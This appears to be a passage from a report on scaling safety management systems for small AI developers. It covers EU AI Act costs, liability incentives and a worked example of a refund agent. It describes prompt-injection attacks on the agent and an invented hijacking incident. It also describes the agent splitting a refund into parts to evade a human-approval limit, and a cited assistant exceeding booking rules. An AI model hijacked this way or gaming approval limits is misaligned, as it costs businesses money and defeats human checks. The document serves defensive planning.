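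An industry estimate is far higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that attacks the Act, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association. The association put the yearly operating cost at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and staff at €100,000. Both estimates call for caution, because the association represents companies that would have to pay and the Commission had a reason to present its own law as cheap.

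For the three-person recruitment company with a turnover of €600,000, the 2021 figures, including verification, come to between €13,000 and €17,500, or 2% to 3% of a year's turnover. The association's operating cost alone would be half of a year's turnover. The company would not normally need outside certification, because it can assess its own tool, and it is unlikely to run a compliance department with only three people. Its cost is therefore probably much closer to the 2021 figures, although the founder's time could easily double that.

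More small companies may have to pay for compliance than the European Commission first thought. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, appliedAI Institute's study of AI start-ups in Germany, finds that the share with high-risk systems is well above the Commission's original assumption. It also finds that compliance costs are not yet reflected in the start-ups' funding.

Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected simpler documentation and other relief for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps to save at least €225 million a year. Three-person companies already qualified for most of this relief, so much of the saving presumably goes to larger ones. The figure also deserves some doubt, because the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission for proposing the changes without a proper impact assessment.

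Official standards and forms could help the smallest companies most, because they reduce the fixed part of the cost. In the European Commission's survey, 20% of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools, and another 27% expected an increase of 20% to 50%. In the illustrative model, if free forms and standards halved the fixed cost from $12,000 to $6,000, the break-even share would fall from 70% to 40% for a one-person company, but only from 10.6% to 10.3% for a company of a hundred.

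### When the losses fall on other people

So far the model has included every loss, whoever suffers it. A founder who thinks only of her company's money will count much less. If the repairs agent misses a gas leak, the tenant may be injured and the landlord may lose a building. The company could owe them millions in damages, but it cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose the four-person company owns $200,000 and has no insurance. An accident does $4 million of damage, of which the company pays $200,000 before it goes bankrupt. With a 2% chance of an accident each year, the company's expected annual loss is $4,000, while the total expected loss, including the public's, is $80,000. The safety system still costs $20,000. If it prevented half of all such accidents, it would save $40,000 a year in total, but only $2,000 of that would go to the company. The company would therefore lose money on the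 system, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

A company with a hundred staff and $10 million in assets would have to pay the full cost of the accident, so it has a stronger financial reason to prevent one. This is a problem with lighter duties for small companies, which are least able to afford the fixed cost of a safety system but also have the least money at stake when their product hurts somebody else.

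A founder has other reasons to be careful. She may lose her customers, her reputation and several years of work, and she probably does not want to injure anyone. If the business is worth another $1 million to her, her expected loss rises to $24,000 a year. The system would still have to prevent 83% of accidents to pay for itself from her point of view, compared with 25% from the public's.

Aviation is a poor guide to this problem. A lone pilot will probably be hurt in any serious crash and so has a powerful reason to prevent one. The developer of the repairs agent could be asleep in another country, in no physical danger, when a tenant smells gas. Evidence that small aviation companies manage with light rules may therefore make small AI companies look safer than they are.

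The threat of a fine does not close the gap either. For most breaches of the AI Act, the recruitment company could be fined at most €18,000, which is about the upper end of the 2021 cost estimate. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €1,800.

Liability insurance could bring the private and public calculations closer together. An insurer that covered the whole $4 million would have to charge at least $80,000 a year, which a company of four might not be able to afford. But if the company's safety system prevented 30% of accidents, the insurer could reduce the premium by $24,000, more than the system costs. The discount would work only if the insurer could tell a system people use from one that exists only on paper. Without good evidence on *s*, the insurer would also struggle to decide how large the discount should be.

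Customers can apply similar pressure. A landlord who could be sued over a missed gas leak has good reason to ask for the test results and the shutdown procedure before signing a contract, and to pay a little more for a product that has both. Tenants do not choose the software and may not know it exists, so they cannot apply this pressure and must rely on the landlord, the law and the founder's conscience for protection.

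## A worked system for a four-person developer

This section uses an invented four-person company that sells a customer service agent to sixty small online shops. The agent answers shoppers' questions and issues refunds. It runs on an open-weight model that the company downloaded, adapted and hosts on rented servers. The founder holds every safety role, two engineers build the product, and a support lead looks after the shops. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and pays about 1,000 refunds, averaging $25 each. The hours, test results and losses given for the company are also invented.

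The product rates high on reach because it serves more than 10,000 people, and high on access because it can pay out money. Two high ratings call for a heavy system, with immediate alerts, monthly reviews and an outside check before major releases.

The founder has no finished standard to copy. NIST was still collecting comments for its AI Agent Standards Initiative in March and April 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Much of what she needs is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. An agent that can pay strangers all night does not clearly meet these conditions, so the founder has to limit its payments to make them low-risk.

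### Twelve elements in 249 hours a year

The hours in the table are assumptions. They cover the time of all four people.

| Element | Smallest form that still works | Who | How often | Assumed hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | One signed page: what the agent must never do, a few measurable objectives, fair treatment for people who report mistakes | Founder | Yearly | 2 |
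| Accountability and responsibilities | A list of who may release, pause and restart the agent | Founder | Yearly, and when somebody joins or leaves | 2 |
| Key safety personnel | The names of the safety manager (the founder), the stand-in (an engineer) and the outside reviewer | Founder | Yearly | 2 |
| Emergency planning | A one-page shutdown procedure and a drill | Stand-in, while the founder watches | Twice a year | 10 |
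| SMS documentation | A four-page manual and one shared folder | Founder | Monthly | 6 |
| Hazard identification | A public reporting address and a random sample of conversations; a team hour on what could go wrong | Support lead; everybody | Weekly; twice a year | 58 |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Ratings and controls for new entries in the hazard log | Founder and an engineer | Monthly | 24 |
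| Performance measurement | A look at unexplained refunds, blocked payments, open hazards and complaints; a check of 60 refunds against the shops' records | Founder; support lead | Weekly; monthly | 49 |
| Management of change | A one-page form, tests and an outside review | An engineer and the founder | About four times a year | 48 |
| Continual improvement | A review of the whole system; an outside audit | Founder | Monthly; yearly | 24 |
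| Training | A session on a real failure at another company | Everybody | Yearly | 8 |
| Safety communication | Fifteen minutes in a team meeting; a note to the shops | Everybody; founder | Monthly; quarterly | 16 |
| **Total** | | | | **249** |

The system takes 249 hours a year. If a full-time job is 1,800 hours, that is 14% of one person's working time, or 3.5% of the whole team's. The founder's share is 106 hours, about two hours a week. Most of the time goes on looking at the product, since hazard identification, measurement and changes take 155 hours and the five policy elements take 22. If the true total were twice as high, the system would still take less than a third of one person's time.

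At an assumed $50 an hour, the staff time costs about $12,500 a year. The outside reviewer spends three hours on each of the four changes and a day on the audit, which at $100 an hour adds $2,000. These figures leave out the time it takes to build the controls and deal with incidents.

They also exclude the work of setting up the system, which might take another 60 hours in the first year. *SMS for Small Organizations* suggests three to four hours for reading the guidance but doesn't estimate the time for the other setup work. It advises introducing one or two parts at a time and reviewing progress after six months. The founder should have the refund limits, the shutdown procedure and the reporting address in place before launch, but can leave the yearly training session until later.

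For setting safety objectives, CASA's advice is more useful to the founder than the two-page sample manual in *SMS for Small Organizations*, which aims simply for no accidents. CASA advises against promises like a zero-accident rate and wants objectives that a company can measure, starting with actions and adding results once there is enough data. The founder can check each week whether she is meeting the objective "We explain every unexplained refund within one working day", whereas she could learn from "no false refunds" only that she had failed.

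CASA also considers an organization more complex if its safety manager holds another key post. By that reasoning, this company needs more outside review than one would expect from its headcount.

### A hidden instruction in a customer's message

A shopper writes to complain about a broken mug and includes a sentence written to look like a note from the shop approving a refund. If the agent follows it, the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes it under "Agent Goal Hijack", the first entry on its list of ten risks for AI agents.

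The founder can't assume that her model will resist prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The attacks worked on all 13, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. The models date from 2025, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newer open-weight models, the kind this company uses, also resist such attacks poorly.

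*SMS for Small Organizations* includes a simple risk grid that the founder can adapt. She scores likelihood as 1, 2 or 3, where 3 means several times a year. She scores severity as 1, 3 or 5 and replaces the aviation definitions with her own: 1 is a loss of under $1,000 for any shop, 3 is a larger loss that a shop would survive, and 5 is a loss that could close a shop. She then multiplies the two scores. A result of 9 or more is unacceptable, 3 to 6 requires a review, and 1 or 2 is acceptable.

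| Part of the log entry | What the founder writes |
|---|---|
| Issue | The agent may treat text in a customer's message as an instruction from the shop |
| What could happen | It pays false refunds, perhaps hundreds in one night |
| Rating without controls | Severity 5 × likelihood 3 = 15, unacceptable |
| Controls on each payment | Only to the card that paid, and never more than the price; above $10, only if the shop's records show a return, a failed delivery or a cancellation; above $40, only if the shop approves |
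| Controls on the total | Without approval, no more than $200 a day per shop and $2,000 a day overall |
| Rating with controls | Severity 1 × likelihood 3 = 3, review |
| Indicator | Unexplained refunds (those with no matching record) per 1,000 refunds; the usual level is 8 |
| Stop rule | Automatic refunds stop after one confirmed hijack, or after three unexplained refunds in a day |
| Action | An engineer adds the daily limits by 1 March; the outside reviewer tries to exceed them by 8 March |

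The controls reduce the severity, but the likelihood stays at 3 because nobody can say that hidden instructions will be rare. A dishonest customer can still get a refund for something they bought, but they cannot send the money to another card. If the alarm failed over a three-day weekend, the shops could lose at most $6,000 in total. The founder keeps that amount in reserve to repay them.

These limits work only if the model cannot change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving the parts of a system separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In this company, the language model reads the message and fills in a form with the order number, amount and reason. Ordinary code then compares the form with the shop's records and pays. A persuasive sentence can make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it has no effect on the code.

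The code must check permissions again for every request. The agencies describe a hypothetical support agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The company also uses a filter to detect suspicious messages, but the founder does not count it in the rating. The agencies say input controls like this can only partly reduce the risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports her caution. It reports that two defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% once the attacker could adapt.

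Approval by the shop is a stronger control if the shopkeeper sees the right evidence. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also gave no sign of it, so a shopkeeper who reads only the agent's summary might approve a false refund. The approval screen should show the customer's full message and the order record.

The rating needs a second opinion. *SMS for Small Organizations* gives a procedure for companies of five to twenty people in which the safety manager rates each risk and somebody else, such as the accountable executive, confirms the rating. Here the founder holds both roles, so the outside reviewer rates the hazard before seeing her score.

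### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose an engineer replays 300 conversations, chosen at random from the past month, and the agent pays no false refunds. The calculation used for the gas-leak tests gives this 95% upper limit on its true failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

At 20,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 1% would mean about 200 false refunds, or a fifth of all refunds the agent pays. The true number may well be zero, but this test cannot distinguish zero from 200. To lower the limit to one false refund a month, the engineer would need about 60,000 tests without a failure.

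A shortcut for this calculation is the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tests with no failures. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is accurate enough for more than about thirty tests.

The rule holds under conditions that are easy to break. The test conversations must be a random sample of those the agent will meet, and one result must not affect another. The agent must not change after the test. The engineer must decide on the number of tests in advance instead of stopping when the results look good, and she must be able to recognise every false refund.

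An attacker breaks the first of these conditions because he does not choose his messages at random. Suppose one hidden instruction in a thousand works on this agent. A test of 300 random instructions has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who keeps trying has a 95% chance of finding one within 3,000 attempts. He can then reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate under these attacks is then close to 100%, although the agent has not changed.

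Limiting the number of messages per customer slows this search down, but an attacker who guesses which open-weight model the company uses can still practise on his own copy. In the competition, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The founder's daily limits are more reliable than her test results because they cap the loss even if every attack succeeds.

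Small numbers also make the monthly check of 60 refunds weak evidence. If the support lead finds no false refunds, the upper limit on their rate is still 4.9%, or 49 in a month with 1,000 refunds. If she averages one a month, she will find two or more in about a quarter of months by chance. The check is still worth the two hours it takes, because a single false refund can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

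The stop rule can take effect after a single confirmed hijack because a pause would only require the shops to approve about 33 refunds a day by hand, while a working attack could spread overnight. The alternative trigger, three unexplained refunds in a day, would cause a false alarm about once a year at the usual rate of such refunds.

### Replacing the underlying model

In May the engineers want to move to a newer open-weight model that costs less to run. The move is optional because the company hosts its own copy of the old one. The founder fills in a one-page form based on the change template in *SMS for Small Organizations*. The form covers what will change, who is responsible, whom the change affects, what could go wrong and what the company will check afterwards.

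Before any tests, she emails the stop rule to the outside reviewer. The company will not release the new model if the model pays any false refund in 300 ordinary conversations, or if any of 200 attack messages leads to a payment outside the limits.

The new model passes. It fills in a false form for 9 of the 200 attack messages, compared with 14 for the old model, and the payment code keeps every payment within the limits. The new model may be safer, as the engineers conclude, but a gap this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if the two models were equally good. The result gives them no reason to relax the limits.

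The reviewer receives the conversations without the founder's conclusion and picks twenty to read. In one, a customer returned a $90 coat. The refund needed the shop's approval, but the agent paid it in three parts of $30. Each part was under the $40 limit and had a matching return, so the automatic test found nothing wrong. The customer got the right amount, but the agent had bypassed the required human check.

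The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "specification gaming" for an agent achieving its goal through a loophole, which can happen without an attacker. In August 2026 the Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

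The engineers fix the loophole by applying the $40 limit to the total refunded on each order. They repeat the tests, and the reviewer agrees to the release.

They then give the new model to two shops for a week. The six agencies recommend this kind of gradual release and warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The trial would reveal an obvious fault but could miss a rare one, because two shops produce only about 150 conversations a week, and a week without failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 2%. The engineers therefore keep the old model ready for another month so they can switch back within minutes.

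### An incident on a Saturday night

In August the founder is on an overnight flight when the agent starts paying false refunds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 20:40 | The agent pays the first of eleven false refunds of $36 |
| 21:30 | The hourly check finds the unexplained refunds, stops automatic payments and alerts the founder and the stand-in |
| 21:45 | The stand-in sends a test request to confirm that the agent can't pay; it keeps answering questions and passes refund requests to the shops |
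| 22:15 | The stand-in copies the logs and writes to all sixty shops, but does not restart payments |
| Sunday | The founder lands and repays the four affected shops $396 |
| Monday | The outside reviewer starts the investigation |

The stand-in had practised the procedure in June. The agencies recommend testing incident procedures like this, and also preventing agents from writing to their own logs. The reviewer has to find out what a hijacked agent did, and needs logs that the agent could not have changed.

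All eleven messages contain the same sentence, which somebody had posted in an online group for bargain hunters. The founder could easily conclude that the model was tricked and the engineers should improve the filter. The reviewer leads the investigation because the founder owns this risk and may have helped cause the incident. The reviewer uses the "five whys", a method that *SMS for Small Organizations* illustrates with an aircraft that collapsed onto its belly in a hangar. An apprentice had put the safety pins in the wrong holes. Further questions revealed an unread service bulletin, an absent supervisor, broken lights and a 12-hour night shift.

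In the refund company, the questions lead to the founder:

1. Why did the agent ask for eleven false refunds? It treated a sentence in the customers' messages as an instruction from the shop.
2. Why did the payment code pay them? The limit for refunds without a matching record had gone up from $10 to $40.
3. Why had it gone up? One shop complained about slow refunds in June, and the founder changed the setting for every shop.
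4. Why did nobody test the change? The change procedure covered new models and new permissions, but not settings.
5. Why did it leave out settings? The founder wrote it alone, and the first outside audit was not due until November.

The indicator had given a faint warning in July, when unexplained refunds rose from the usual 8 per 1,000 to 13. The founder put this down to chance, which was reasonable, since a rise that large would happen by chance in about one month in sixteen. But she had changed the limit only a few weeks earlier, and even a small movement deserves a closer look when it comes soon after a change.

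The founder restores the $10 limit, and any change to a payment setting now requires the change form. The engineers add the eleven messages and variations on them to the tests. The hazard log records the eleven payments as one incident because they had the same cause. Automatic refunds resume on Thursday, after the reviewer has seen the new test results. The founder sends the details to two other small developers whose agents handle refunds.

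### The same agent with one person or a bank account

The next table compares the original company with two variations. In the first, the founder's three colleagues have left. In the second, all four people remain, but the agent can also send refunds from the shops' bank accounts to any account a customer names. The hours are again assumptions.

| | Four people, card refunds | One person, card refunds | Four people, bank payments |
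|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours a year | 249 | 208 | 302 |
| Founder's share of those hours | 106 (6% of her time) | 208 (12%) | 120 (7%) |
| Outside help, hours a year | 20 | 28 | 60 |
| Who can stop the agent | Founder or an engineer | Founder or an outside stand-in | Founder, an engineer or the shop |
| Largest payment without approval | $40 | $40 while she is on call, otherwise none | None by bank transfer |

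A lone founder saves only 41 hours, because few of the tasks depend on having colleagues. She no longer needs team meetings or a joint session to rate hazards, but someone still has to read the conversations, check the refunds and test each new model. Her safety work almost doubles, to about four hours a week, and she also takes over everyone else's product work.

She also no longer has the support lead, who read the conversations and hadn't built the agent, or the engineer who could stop it on a Saturday night. Another developer can stand in for her. A shopkeeper could meet with her twice a year to discuss what might go wrong, and would probably know more about refund fraud than she does.

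A lone founder may do better to apply the same fix as for the invoice-paying agent, so that the agent only drafts refunds and the shops approve them. If each approval takes a minute and there are 1,000 refunds a month, each of the sixty shops would spend about 17 minutes a month on approvals. The agent could no longer pay out money, which would leave reach as its only high rating and reduce the heavy system to a medium one. This would work equally well for the four-person company, which keeps automatic refunds mainly because shoppers like to get their money back at night.

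Sending refunds by bank transfer removes the most useful control in the original design. A card refund can only go back to the card that paid, so a cheat must first buy something. With a bank transfer, the account number comes from the customer's message, which an attacker controls, and the bank may be unable to recover the money.

Stolen access becomes more dangerous too. The six agencies describe an imaginary purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to it can approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made them. If somebody steals the refund company's access to a shop's bank account, the limits in the company's code no longer help, because the thief can bypass that code.

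The agencies want a person to approve any action with a serious impact before an agent takes it, so the agent should prepare bank transfers but not send them. Somebody at the shop approves each one in the bank's app, after checking the account number against a source other than the message. The company holds four shutdown drills a year instead of two and compares every transfer with the bank statements each week. It also pays a security specialist to spend 40 hours trying to break in before launch, since a reviewer who mainly reads conversations may know little about payment fraud.

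Even then, the risk scores too high on the founder's grid. A thief who emptied a shop's main account could close the shop, so the severity is 5. To get the score below 9, she would have to rate the likelihood as 1, or very unlikely, and no test she can afford would justify that. Reducing the severity is easier. If each shop opens a separate account for refunds, keeps no more than $500 in it and gives the agent access only to that account, a thief can take at most $500.
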